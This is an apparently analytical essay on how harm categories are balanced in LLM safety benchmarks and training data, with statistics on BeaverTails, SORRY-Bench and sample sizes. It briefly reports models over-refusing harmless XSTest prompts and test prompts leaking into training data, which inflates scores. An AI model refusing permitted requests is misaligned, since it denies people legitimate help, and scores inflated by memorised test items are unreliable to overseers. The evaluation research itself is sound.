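| Promotion of social stereotypes | |

According to the paper's abstract, fraud was represented more than three times as often as self-harm. The introduction gives the gap between self-harm and the most common topics as "nearly" three times, so the factor is best taken as about three. Xie and colleagues point out that failures in the less represented categories can be just as serious as those in the common ones.

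The comparison pools the ten datasets, so the larger ones count for more. SimpleSafetyTests devotes a fifth of its prompts to suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, but those 20 prompts make little difference among 3,656. The audit shows that few of the pooled prompts concern self-harm, but not that every dataset neglects it.

The pooled counts may also include duplicates. Xie and colleagues describe removing these later, when they selected prompts for their own benchmark. By then many classes had too few usable prompts for a balanced set, so the team had to write new ones.

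The imbalance affects scores because models refuse some classes of request far more often than others. When the team tested more than 50 models on the finished benchmark, most complied with few or none of the requests for hate speech or help with crimes. Most did comply with requests for legal advice, which only Gemini 1.5 Flash consistently refused. A test set dominated by hacking and fraud would therefore give most of these models a lower pooled failure rate than one with many requests for advice, even with the same judge.

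### How BeaverTails is distributed

BeaverTails, which was not among the ten datasets, is much more imbalanced. The appendix of *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* lists how many rows of the 333,963-row release carry each harm label. The table below adds the counts for the training and test splits and gives percentages calculated from them.

| Harm category | Rows with this label | Share of all harm labels | Share of unsafe rows |
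|---|---|---|---|
| Violence, aiding and abetting, incitement | 88,589 | 28.4% | 47.9% |
| Non-violent unethical behaviour | 66,721 | 21.4% | 36.1% |
| Financial crime, property crime, theft | 32,159 | 10.3% | 17.4% |
| Hate speech, offensive language | 30,100 | 9.6% | 16.3% |
| Discrimination, stereotype, injustice | 26,778 | 8.6% | 14.5% |
| Drug abuse, weapons, banned substances | 18,577 | 5.9% | 10.0% |
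| Privacy violation | 16,517 | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| Controversial topics, politics | 10,214 | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| Sexually explicit, adult content | 7,617 | 2.4% | 4.1% |
| Misinformation about ethics, laws and safety | 4,243 | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Animal abuse | 3,920 | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| Terrorism, organised crime | 2,735 | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| Self-harm | 2,256 | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Child abuse | 1,840 | 0.6% | 1.0% |

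The largest category in BeaverTails has 48 times as many rows as the smallest. The two largest account for half of all harm labels, and the five smallest for less than 5%. As in the SORRY-Bench audit, self-harm and animal abuse are among the small categories. Privacy is not, although its category in BeaverTails is probably broader than SORRY-Bench's class for personal information.

The normalised entropy is 0.80 and the effective number of categories is 8.2 out of 14. Small categories contribute very little to the entropy, so deleting every row on child abuse would lower it only to 0.79. The size of the smallest categories therefore also matters to a tester who cares about rare but serious harms.

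The size of the smallest category also limits what researchers can do with a dataset. *SafeSteer* (2025), a paper on steering a model away from unsafe answers as it generates text, used 1,500 harmful examples for each BeaverTails category it studied. That is 90% of the 1,664 child abuse rows in the training split, but less than 6% of the hate speech rows.

### What multiple labels do to the count

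The last column of the table adds up to 169% because one row can have several labels. For example, an annotator could label a response that helps someone plan a robbery as violence, financial crime and unethical behaviour, and the row would count three times. The roughly 185,000 unsafe rows have 312,266 harm labels, an average of 1.7 per row. Ji and colleagues warn that labels also overlap in the pie charts in their paper.

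Entropy requires shares that add up to 100%, so the tester has to decide how to treat rows with several labels. The figures above count every label equally, which gives more weight to rows with many labels. The tester could instead divide each row equally among its labels, so that a row with three labels adds a third to each category, or have annotators choose one main label per row. These methods can give different results for the same dataset, and the last two require the individual rows because the published totals do not show which labels occur together.

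Some labels often occur together. Ji and colleagues report a correlation of 0.408 between discrimination and hate speech, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the two labels always appear together. If that figure holds for all the rows of the larger release, about 13,000 rows have both labels, nearly half of the rows on discrimination. The two categories' counts add up to 56,878, but they would cover only about 44,000 different rows, so two categories that look well filled may partly contain the same material.

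Violence and non-violent unethical behaviour are also notably correlated. Ji and colleagues explain that the violence category includes incitement and detailed instructions for crimes that need no physical force. Its 88,589 rows are therefore not all about physically hurting someone, and a dataset with a very large "violence" category can still contain relatively few prompts about physical harm.

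Finally, these counts describe annotated pairs, not prompts. If the prompts behind the child abuse rows have a typical number of annotations, the 1,840 rows come from perhaps 100 to 200 different prompts. An exact count would require grouping the rows by prompt and deciding how to treat prompts whose responses have different labels, since the same prompt may get a harmful response once and a safe one the next time.

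### Where the imbalance comes from

Some of the imbalance in BeaverTails probably comes from the earlier red-teaming conversations that supplied many of its prompts. In those conversations, people tried to provoke a model into giving harmful responses. They chose what to try, and nobody had asked them to fill 14 categories evenly. Later teams that reuse BeaverTails also inherit the resulting imbalance.

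*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives some insight into how this happens. The researchers interviewed 22 people, of whom 12 had created their own red-teaming datasets and 10 had reused existing ones. They found candidates mainly through Hugging Face and Papers with Code and invited 76, starting with those whose work had the most downloads, stars and citations.

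Some interviewees reused datasets because they had few alternatives when they did their research. Another chose a dataset because earlier papers had used it, which allowed a fair comparison of results. Both reasons favour datasets that are already popular, and therefore the existing distribution of topics. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that those who reused data often adopted its definitions of harm as well, and rarely questioned them.

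Researchers can increase the imbalance when they select prompts from a dataset. One interviewee, who drew harmful instructions from AdvBench, chose mostly requests for illegal suggestions because they seemed "most important and most straightforward", and considered fake news about celebrities less severe. This is reasonable for a single experiment, but if many researchers choose the same way, clear-cut crimes will gain prompts while harms that are harder to define will still have few. Another interviewee removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because their labels did not match his understanding of copyright violation.

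Expertise may matter too. One interviewee said that judging an answer about making poison gas requires a professional, and none of the 22 interviewees had worked with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming. A team of computer scientists can easily write and check a phishing prompt, but would find it harder to do the same for prompts about chemical weapons or medical emergencies.

Automatic filters can have a similar effect. Two interviewees used existing classifiers to pick out harmful prompts or responses, so the classifiers' definitions of harm influenced what remained. If a classifier recognises insults well but misses financial exploitation, the filtered dataset will be skewed towards insults, whatever the original proportions.

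One interviewee considered a dataset representative because it had examples from every category of a published taxonomy, but those categories could still be unevenly filled. Another found that many BeaverTails entries reworded the same harmful action, so even a large category may be less varied than one would expect from its size.

The study is small, and 15 of the interviewees were PhD students. Only three of the 16 people invited from industry took part. The study shows how imbalance can arise and spread, but not how much of it comes from each cause.

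### How the taxonomy changes the result

Balance is always relative to a taxonomy. Merging or splitting categories changes every measure without adding or removing a prompt, as the earlier example shows:

| Change to the taxonomy | Shares | Ratio | Normalised entropy | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70%, 20%, 7%, 3% | 23.3 | 0.62 | 2.4 of 4 |
| Merge the two smallest categories | 70%, 20%, 10% | 7.0 | 0.73 | 2.2 of 3 |
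| Split the largest category in half | 35%, 35%, 20%, 7%, 3% | 11.7 | 0.84 | 3.9 of 5 |

Both changes improve the ratio and the normalised entropy, so a developer could make an unbalanced dataset look better by combining its small categories into "other harms". The effective number is harder to manipulate this way because merging can never increase it, although splitting categories can. A tester can compare two datasets on these measures only after sorting both into the same taxonomy.

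SORRY-Bench is perfectly balanced across its 44 classes but not across its four domains. Each class has ten base prompts, so the ratio is 1 and the effective number is 44. The domains contain different numbers of classes, so they have 50, 190, 150 and 50 prompts, which gives a ratio of 3.8, a normalised entropy of 0.88 and an effective number of 3.4 out of 4. A pooled average over the benchmark therefore gives help with crimes almost four times the weight of hate speech.

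The same thing happens in any set with equal numbers of prompts in its narrow categories, unless each broad category contains the same number of narrow ones. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses a set of prompts balanced across categories based on AIR-Bench's narrower ones. Its mapping places both unfair market practices and the disempowerment of workers under economic harm, which therefore gets at least two categories' worth of prompts. CatQA avoids the problem because all its categories have the same number of equally sized subcategories. Real harms do not divide this evenly, and taxonomies drawn from laws or company policies rarely do either.

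Overlapping categories also make the counts less certain. Zhu and colleagues note that some categories in SafetyFlowBench's automatically generated taxonomy may overlap across its seven top-level dimensions. If a prompt fits two categories, either assignment is correct, but the choice changes the measured balance.

### Mapping errors and small categories

Mistakes in sorting prompts affect small categories most. Suppose a dataset has 300 prompts on fraud and 20 on self-harm, and a classifier wrongly places 2% of the fraud prompts under self-harm. Fraud drops to 294 prompts, a decrease of only 2%. Self-harm grows to 26, an increase of 30%, and the ratio between the two falls from 15 to 11.3. The self-harm category now looks better filled, but almost a quarter of its prompts are about fraud.

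Even a good classifier can cause this problem. SALAD-Bench's automatic labels differed from human ones in 5.7% of cases. At that error rate, GPT-4 would have misplaced about 208 of the 3,656 prompts in the SORRY-Bench audit, two and a half times the number in an average class. Random errors tend to make a dataset look more balanced than it is, because large categories lose more prompts than they gain. Systematic errors can make it look either more or less balanced. For example, a classifier might place most requests about animal cruelty under violent crime, making a small category look almost empty.

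The human review in the SORRY-Bench audit concentrated on prompts that GPT-4 had placed under "Others", so it would not have caught a self-harm prompt that GPT-4 had wrongly placed under violent crime. Such errors are unlikely to explain the broad pattern, since it would take a great many of them to produce a threefold gap between fraud and self-harm. The exact size of a small category is less certain. A tester can check it by reading every prompt in the small categories, which takes little time, and then searching the large categories for prompts that belong in the small ones.

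## Deciding how many prompts each category should have

The number of prompts in a category determines its weight in a pooled average and limits how precisely a tester can measure a model's failure rate in that category. The tester can change the weights after the test, but needs more prompts to measure the failure rate more precisely.

### What imbalance does to a score

Suppose a test set has 900 prompts about fraud and 100 about self-harm, and a model fails on 1% of the fraud prompts and 20% of the self-harm prompts. That makes 9 failures on fraud and 20 on self-harm. The pooled average is 29 out of 1,000, or 2.9%, while the category average is (1% + 20%) / 2, or 10.5%.

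The choice of average can also change which model looks safer. Suppose a second model fails on 4% of the fraud prompts and 2% of the self-harm prompts. Its pooled average of 3.8% makes it look less safe than the first model, but its category average of 3.0% makes it look much safer.

Pooling several datasets has the same effect. The test that Vishnubhotla and colleagues assembled from four sources has these implied weights:

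| Source | Prompts | Weight in a pooled average |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails evaluation set | 700 | 38.0% |
| Harmful prompts from the BeaverTails test split | 500 | 27.2% |
| SORRY-Bench base prompts | 440 | 23.9% |
| XSTest unsafe prompts | 200 | 10.9% |

Giving each source 25% would more than double the influence of XSTest, but BeaverTails would still make up half the score because it appears twice. The weights matter because the results differed by source. After the team trained Llama-8B on school mathematics problems, the model gave harmful responses much less often than the original on SORRY-Bench, but more often on the prompts from the BeaverTails test split.

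*RePolicy* (2026), which presents a safeguard for AI agents, avoids this problem by weighting its six benchmarks equally in the main score. The benchmarks have between 289 and 2,653 examples, so pooling would have given the largest about nine times the weight of the smallest. *RePolicy* keeps the pooled score only as a diagnostic. *Gate AI* (2026), a report on security tests for language models, gives both averages and treats a large gap between them as a reason to examine the individual sources. The same practice works for harm categories, where a reader who sees 2.9% next to 10.5% knows that the model does worse in the smaller categories.

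### How much failure rates differ between categories

Xie and colleagues tested 56 models, all now outdated, on SORRY-Bench. On average, the models complied with only 9% to 11% of the requests about harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes. In eight of the 44 classes, average compliance was 50% or more.

Some of these differences reflect developers' policies. In 41 classes, at least one model refused every request, so refusing was possible. GPT-4o refused all ten requests for sexually explicit content but answered most requests for advice on adult topics. This matches the rules OpenAI published in May 2024, which allowed discussion of adult topics but not erotica.

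A later evaluation, *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025), found similar gaps. It tested models in ten domains, and 73.2% of responses were safe on average. Twelve of the 20 models had a perfect score in at least one domain. However, none of the six best models, all with averages above 83%, responded safely to more than half of the prompts on privacy and impersonation. If the domains were equally weighted, leaving out this one would raise an 83% average to at least 86.7%.

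Adding prompts to a category is less useful when its meaning differs between benchmarks. Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared how different benchmarks ranked the same models within each category, using a rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones). The average correlation was 0.84 for fraud, but only 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence, 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. A benchmark's privacy ranking correlated more strongly with its own rankings for other harms (0.69) than with another benchmark's privacy ranking.

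The analysis is exploratory and matched categories by name even where their prompts differed. Still, it suggests that testers should define privacy harm and set the judge's rules before writing hundreds of privacy prompts. Otherwise, they may get a precise figure that conflicts with another benchmark's.

### What reweighting cannot correct

A tester can combine category failure rates $f_k$ with any weights $w_k$ that add up to 1:

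$$S = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_K f_K$$

The pooled and category averages are both special cases of this formula, so the tester with 900 fraud prompts and 100 self-harm prompts can correct the skew without writing new prompts.

The self-harm rate remains uncertain, however. With 20 failures in 100 prompts, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 29%. With 100 failures in 500 prompts, the interval would be 17% to 24%. The standard error, which measures the typical size of random error, shows how this affects the category average:

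$$SE(C) = \frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{f_k(1-f_k)}{n_k}}$$

If a benchmark has 900 fraud prompts and 100 self-harm prompts, and each category is weighted to count for half the score, the score's standard error is 2.0 percentage points. With 500 prompts in each category, it is 0.9 points, though the total number of prompts and the expected score are the same. The error is larger in the first case because the self-harm rate counts for half the score but is estimated from only a tenth of the prompts.

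### How many prompts a category needs

A category with no observed failures can still have a substantial failure rate. If the true rate is $f$, the chance that $n$ independent prompts draw no failures is $(1-f)^n$. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$f_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

A common shortcut, the "rule of three", approximates this bound as $3/n$. The table applies the exact formula to the category sizes of several benchmarks:

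| Prompts in the category | Example | Upper bound with no failures | Chance of seeing a failure if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | SORRY-Bench | 25.9% | 40% |
| 20 | SimpleSafetyTests | 13.9% | 64% |
| 50 | CatQA | 5.8% | 92% |
| 100 | SafeBench | 3.0% | 99.4% |
| 200 | SALAD-Bench minimum | 1.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | AILuminate | 0.3% | Over 99.9% |

A tester can also start from the failure rate that matters and calculate the number of prompts needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure:

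$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)}$$

This gives 59 prompts for a failure rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

SORRY-Bench has ten prompts per class, far fewer than 59. Suppose a model has a true failure rate of 5% in every class. Each class then has a 60% chance of showing no failures, so about 26 of the 44 classes would show none and the other 18 would show failure rates of 10% or more. A developer might mistake these chance differences for real strengths and weaknesses. Averaging over 56 models, as Xie and colleagues did, does not fully solve this, because every model received the same ten prompts per class. Results for broader groups are more reliable. For example, no failures on the 190 prompts about crimes and torts would give an upper bound of 1.6% on the failure rate. Expanding every class to 59 prompts would require 2,596 base prompts instead of 440.

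Even AILuminate's 1,000 prompts per category are too few to show with 95% confidence that a model meets the standard for its strictest grade. *AILuminate* sets the threshold for "Excellent" at 0.1% unsafe responses, both overall and for each hazard. A model with no failures in a category meets that threshold, but the 95% upper bound on its true failure rate is still 0.3%.

These calculations assume that the prompts are independent and representative. Independent prompts each add separate information, which is not the case when many are rewordings of the same request. Representative prompts resemble a random sample of the requests the tester wants to draw conclusions about.

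Prompts written by hand or filtered for difficulty are rarely a random sample of any larger population, so a tester should read an upper bound of 3% as applying only to prompts like those in the test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attempts at misuse.

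Sending each prompt several times makes its label more reliable, but it doesn't fix a category with too few prompts, because it adds no new ones. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 responses per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, using different random seeds and temperatures. A single response matched the majority label 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three responses matched it 95% of the time.

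Reports should also state whether they count prompts or responses. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which describes a test with 328 prompts and five responses to each. Four prompts had at least one harmful response, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. The card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so readers cannot work out how often a response was harmful.

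Comparing two models takes more prompts than setting an upper bound on one model's failure rate. Kaur calculates that detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability takes about 3,679 prompts per model. The same formula gives only about 155 for a drop from 20% to 10%. A category of a few hundred prompts can therefore reveal that a model's failure rate has halved only if the model failed often to begin with.

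### Arguments for and against equal counts

The main argument for equal counts, and the one behind SORRY-Bench, is that rare topics can be as serious as common ones. Equal counts also give every category the same upper bound on the failure rate when a model has no failures, so no category gets a clean result merely because it is small. The average over all prompts equals the average of the category scores, which leaves less room for confusion or selective reporting. If a developer leaves out a category that its policy permits, the remaining categories still have equal weights.

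MLCommons applied the principle to simulated users as well as harm categories, telling its suppliers to spread prompts evenly over naive and more knowledgeable users. This makes it less likely that one category looks worse than another only because more of its prompts use misleading framings.

Equal counts, though, give unqualified legal advice the same weight as child-related crimes, and a kind of harm gets more weight if the taxonomy splits it into more categories. They also give equal precision only when failure rates are similar. With 500 prompts per category, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points for fraud at a failure rate of 1% and 1.8 points for self-harm at 20%.

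A tester who knew these rates in advance could allocate about 800 of the 1,000 prompts to self-harm. This would lower the standard error of the category average from 0.92 to 0.79 points, a modest gain. The best allocation would also differ for the next model, whose failure rates the tester doesn't know yet. Equal counts are therefore a sensible default for a benchmark that will be used to test many models.

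### Weighting by demand, severity or policy

A tester may still have good reasons to weight some categories more heavily than others. The table shows how different weights would change the score of the model that fails on 1% of fraud prompts and 20% of self-harm prompts. It uses invented shares of user requests.

| Basis for the weights | Fraud | Self-harm | Overall failure score |
|---|---|---|---|
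| Number of prompts, 900 and 100 | 90% | 10% | 2.9% |
| Equal categories | 50% | 50% | 10.5% |
| User requests, 98% about fraud and 2% about self-harm | 98% | 2% | 1.4% |
| Severity, with self-harm counting 5 times as much | 17% | 83% | 16.8% |
| Severity, with self-harm counting 24 times as much | 4% | 96% | 19.2% |
| A policy that leaves out self-harm | 100% | 0% | 1.0% |

Weighting categories by how often users make each kind of request suits a company that wants to estimate how many harmful answers its product will give. This method requires data on real requests, which companies rarely publish and which changes over time. Even with the right weights, the estimate will be inaccurate if the prompts within each category don't resemble real requests.

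Using demand to set the number of prompts is riskier than using it to set the weights. If 2% of requests concern self-harm, a proportional set of 1,000 prompts would contain only 20 about it. The tester could miss a failure rate of over 10%, and those failures could be very serious. A better approach is to test self-harm with enough prompts and apply the 2% weight afterwards.

**Severity.** *AILuminate* uses the OECD's definition of risk, which combines an event's probability with the severity of its consequences. Demand covers only part of the probability and none of the severity. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark for scientific risks, gives each query a severity level from 1 to 5 and multiplies the response's harm score by that level. A substantive refusal scores zero. This gives severe harms more influence without requiring more prompts about them.

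The size of such weights is a matter of judgment. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical advice, weights mild, moderate and severe harms in the ratio 1:8:24. The researchers chose this ratio from a range of candidates because it produced stable rankings. Stability is a reasonable technical criterion, but it does not show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. Severity can also vary widely within a category. Fraud, for example, may cost a victim a few dollars or their life savings.

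Severe harms may justify more prompts as well as more weight, because a tester needs stronger evidence before ruling them out. Kaur calculates how many prompts a model must pass without failure when releasing an unsafe model costs $L$ times as much as an unnecessary delay. If the tester starts with even odds and compares an unacceptable failure rate $p$ with an acceptable rate $q$, the number is approximately

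$$n \approx \frac{\ln L}{p-q}$$

For rates of 1% and 0.5%, Kaur's exact figures are 458 prompts if an unsafe release is ten times as bad and 915, only about twice as many, if it is 100 times as bad.

The number of prompts needed depends heavily on the failure rate. For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 prompts, a 95% chance of seeing it requires almost 300,000 prompts. Kaur argues that developers should then rely on other evidence, since no benchmark of practical size would be enough. Experts who adapt their attempts to a particular model could be much more efficient. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a campaign of such attempts succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the unacceptable failure rate were 0.1%, one unsuccessful campaign would provide as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 fixed prompts with no failures.

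A company has little reason to count failures on requests that it deliberately allows. *AILuminate* lets users of its standard exclude sexual content and specialised advice, which may be acceptable in some products. The choice of policy can change the result considerably. Zeng and colleagues found that the best Claude 3 models refused 89% of all AIR-Bench prompts. The Claude 3 models averaged only about 71% on the 11 categories that correspond to unacceptable or high risks under the EU AI Act.

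A developer could also use its policy to hide a weakness. In the example above, leaving out self-harm would reduce the failure score from 10.5% to 1.0%. Policies also change. In January 2024, OpenAI removed military uses from the list of risks in its usage policy, and later versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused fewer than 10% of AIR-Bench's prompts on the subject. A score limited to the current policy would not show those results. Developers should therefore publish the results for every category alongside any score based on their own policy.

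A tester can combine these approaches by setting a minimum size for every category and adding prompts where severity or uncertainty justifies them. SALAD-Bench, for example, sets a minimum of 200 questions. A set of 1,000 prompts with at least 59 per category can cover at most 16 categories. A tester with 44 categories would have to write more prompts or report results for broader groups. The main score can weight categories equally regardless of size, and a separate, clearly labelled score can weight them by demand or severity.

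### Balance in training data

Even if a test set has the same number of prompts in each category, training data may not need to. Each test prompt measures how a model responds to one kind of request, but training on examples of one harm can also change how the model responds to others.

*Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) studied this by increasing one type of harmful data while keeping two others fixed. At first, the model became safer on the growing type and on one of the fixed types. Adding more data kept improving safety on the growing type but brought no significant improvement on that fixed type. This suggests that a large category cannot fully make up for a small one. However, the total amount of data grew along with the imbalance, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of balance.

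*DT-Guard* (2026), which describes a model for detecting unsafe text, used sampling to limit the dominant risk categories in its training data and keep the rare ones. Because it also adjusted the proportions of safe, unsafe and borderline examples, the model's overall performance cannot show how much the category balance contributed.

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, came much closer to varying balance alone. They trained Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus a small number of safety examples from a pool of 2,483. They chose these examples either at random or evenly across harm categories, using the same total number each time. A language model had assigned the categories. The team then measured harmfulness on the 700 BeaverTails evaluation prompts, on a scale from 0 to 4, and the share of SALAD-Bench attack prompts that drew unsafe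 responses:

| Safety examples | BeaverTails, random | BeaverTails, balanced | SALAD-Bench, random | SALAD-Bench, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 ± 0.06 | 2.13 ± 0.05 | 50.7% ± 2.5 | 49.5% ± 1.8 |
| 150 | 1.48 ± 0.11 | 1.32 ± 0.06 | 27.4% ± 3.7 | 23.4% ± 1.1 |
| 350 | 0.75 ± 0.06 | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 10.5% ± 1.4 | 10.7% ± 0.8 |
| 500 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 8.7% ± 0.9 | 8.4% ± 0.6 |
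| 1,000 | 0.57 ± 0.03 | 0.53 ± 0.02 | 7.1% ± 0.9 | 6.4% ± 0.6 |

Balanced sampling usually did slightly better, most clearly with 150 examples, but the ranges overlap at every size. The number of examples mattered much more than their balance. Each figure is an average over a whole test, so it cannot show whether the rarest categories benefited most.

Pham and colleagues got larger improvements from a version that sampled evenly and used only examples in which the model refuses a harmful request. With 150 examples, it lowered the BeaverTails score to 1.19. That version changed the type of response as well as the balance, so its extra gain is not evidence that balance helps. Adding more safety examples also made the models refuse more of XSTest's harmless prompts. Enlarging every small category in a training set may therefore increase over-refusal, whereas adding prompts to a test set does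 not affect the model.

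## Checking for repetition, age and missing languages inside a category

The calculations in the previous section assume that every prompt adds separate information about a relevant kind of request. A category with enough prompts can still fail to meet this assumption if its prompts repeat each other, describe the harms of several years ago, appear in the training data of the model under test, or exist in only one language. Counting prompts doesn't reveal these problems, so each needs its own check.

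### Repeated requests

To find repeated requests, a tester compares every prompt in a category with every other. Even 100 prompts make 4,950 pairs, so a program usually does the first pass. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, or vector, and gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The usual measure of how close two vectors $a$ and $b$ are is their cosine similarity:

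$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

On measures of embedding similarity, identical texts score 1 and unrelated ones score much lower. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a benchmark for testing judges, used an Nvidia embedding model to reduce redundancy in a pool of more than 22,000 harmful prompts. To select prompts unrelated to each other, it required a similarity below 0.2.

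The tester then chooses a threshold and treats any pair above it as duplicates. A threshold of 0.99 finds little more than copies. A lower one also finds rewordings, but it starts to merge requests that are really different. Since no single value suits every dataset, Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, tried thresholds from 0.7 to 0.99 on AdvBench and HarmBench. For comparison, they took samples of the same sizes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They counted a prompt as unique if no other prompt in its dataset reached the threshold:

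| Dataset | Unique at 0.85 | Mathematics sample, unique at 0.85 | Threshold needed for 85% unique | Mathematics sample, threshold needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | About 11% | Nearly 94% | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| HarmBench | 84% | 96.5% | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Even at a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts had a near-identical partner, and at 0.99 over 11% were almost exact copies. HarmBench has much less repetition. At a threshold of 0.85, its share of distinct prompts falls just short of the 85% that Golchin and Wetter consider a reasonable target. They also found that both datasets rely heavily on overtly alarming wording, which people with real intent to cause harm seldom use.

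About 234 AdvBench prompts, or 45%, belong to groups of duplicates. A tester can keep one prompt from each group, so fewer than 234 need deleting. The number would be 117 if the duplicates came in pairs and 208 if they came in groups of nine.

Duplicates make a result look more precise than it is. Suppose that a category has $n$ prompts in groups of $m$ rewordings, and that $\rho$ is the correlation between a model's results within a group. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent prompts that would carry the same information:

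$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If a category has 60 prompts in groups of three and a model always treats the three alike ($\rho = 1$), the category is equivalent to only 20 independent prompts. The upper bound on the failure rate when no failures are observed then rises from 4.9% to 13.9%. With $\rho = 0.5$, the category is equivalent to 30 prompts and the bound is 9.5%. Duplicates can make a model look safer than it is, as Golchin and Wetter argue, but they can also make it look less safe. A model that fails on a request and its nine near-copies is counted as failing ten times for one weakness.

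Similarity scores are also sometimes wrong. XSTest's question about killing a computer process has almost the same wording as its unsafe contrast about killing a person, yet a tester needs both. Conversely, two prompts with few words in common can be requests for the same help. Reading the pairs just above and below the threshold before deleting anything helps catch both errors. A second comparison across categories will find duplicates filed under different harms.

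### Outdated harms

The prompts in a category can all be different and still miss what people ask about now. In *ASTRAL*, Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025) examined 839 drug-related entries in BeaverTails and found one mention of fentanyl, the synthetic opioid involved in most US overdose deaths in the early 2020s. The entries mostly concerned older drugs such as cocaine and methamphetamine. The larger BeaverTails release has 18,577 rows labelled for drugs, weapons and banned substances, so the 839 are probably a subset, and the share of entries mentioning fentanyl may differ in the full dataset.

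Ugarte and colleagues present this as a sign that datasets become obsolete. Age is at most part of the explanation, because fentanyl was already a leading cause of overdose deaths when BeaverTails came out in 2023. The people who wrote the original prompts probably named the drugs that came to mind, which can leave the same gap in a new dataset.

A reviewer can check whether a category is out of date by listing 10 or 20 current examples of the harm, taken from recent reports by health agencies, police or consumer organisations, and counting the prompts that mention each one. The search should include slang and common misspellings. A fraud category might have dozens of prompts about forged cheques and none about cloned voices. Scams, drugs and hacking change faster than threats and insults, so those categories need checking more often.

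A missing example matters most if models respond to it differently from the examples already in the category. The tester can replace an older drug or scam with a newer one in a few prompts and see whether the failure rate changes. If it does, the category needs new prompts. Ugarte and colleagues generate these with a language model that can search the web.

### Prompts that a model has trained on

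Ugarte and colleagues also warn that developers can use published prompts to train later models. A model may then have learned how to respond to those exact prompts, so a good score is weak evidence of how it will respond to new ones.

In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, to refuse in a supportive way, for example by referring people to crisis services. From 54,109 prompts in 16 public safety benchmarks, they built 8,019 training and test examples in five risk areas, including self-harm and weapons. They then found that 37 of the 440 base prompts in SORRY-Bench were already in their training data. They removed these and all their reworded variants, which left 403 base prompts.

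The 37 prompts are 8.4% of the benchmark, and leaving them in would have changed the overall score only slightly. A model that complies with 17.1% of unfamiliar prompts and none of the 37 would score 15.7% overall. The effect on individual categories could be much larger, because SORRY-Bench has only ten prompts per category and the 37 probably fall in a few of them, given that the training data covered only five risk areas.

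Removing exact matches may not be enough either. After training, the model complied with none of the 403 remaining SORRY-Bench prompts, compared with 17.1% before. But it refused only 17% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, down from 59%. Barmina and colleagues conclude that the training generalised poorly beyond its five areas. The shared origin of the data may also have improved the SORRY-Bench result, since that benchmark adapted some of its prompts from older public datasets and the remaining 403 may still resemble the training examples.

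Developers can search their training data for each test prompt, first for exact matches (ignoring capitals and punctuation) and then for near matches with the similarity check above. Outside testers, who rarely have access to that data, can instead write new prompts for the same harms and compare the failure rates. A much lower failure rate on the published prompts suggests that the training data included them, although the new prompts may just be harder.

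### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that the differences between them could be chance. This is the definition in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which uses the term "stagnation" for top models that cluster together well below the ceiling. Its saturation index compares the best score, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$:

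$$S = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right), \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to the expected random error. Akhtar and colleagues calculate this error using the square root of the number of test items, $n$, instead of the usual $n$, so that very large benchmarks do not dominate.

If the best model refuses 98% of SORRY-Bench's 440 base prompts and the fifth best refuses 96%, the index is 0.87, which counts as high saturation. Using $n$ instead of its square root would give 0.05, which counts as low. Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice on their 60 benchmarks, most of which measure capabilities such as reasoning and coding. The order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18.3% stayed in the same saturation band. Their finding that 29 of the 60 are highly saturated therefore depends a good deal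 on the formula.

Older benchmarks and those with fewer items tended to be more saturated. Keeping the test items private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so that result is weak.

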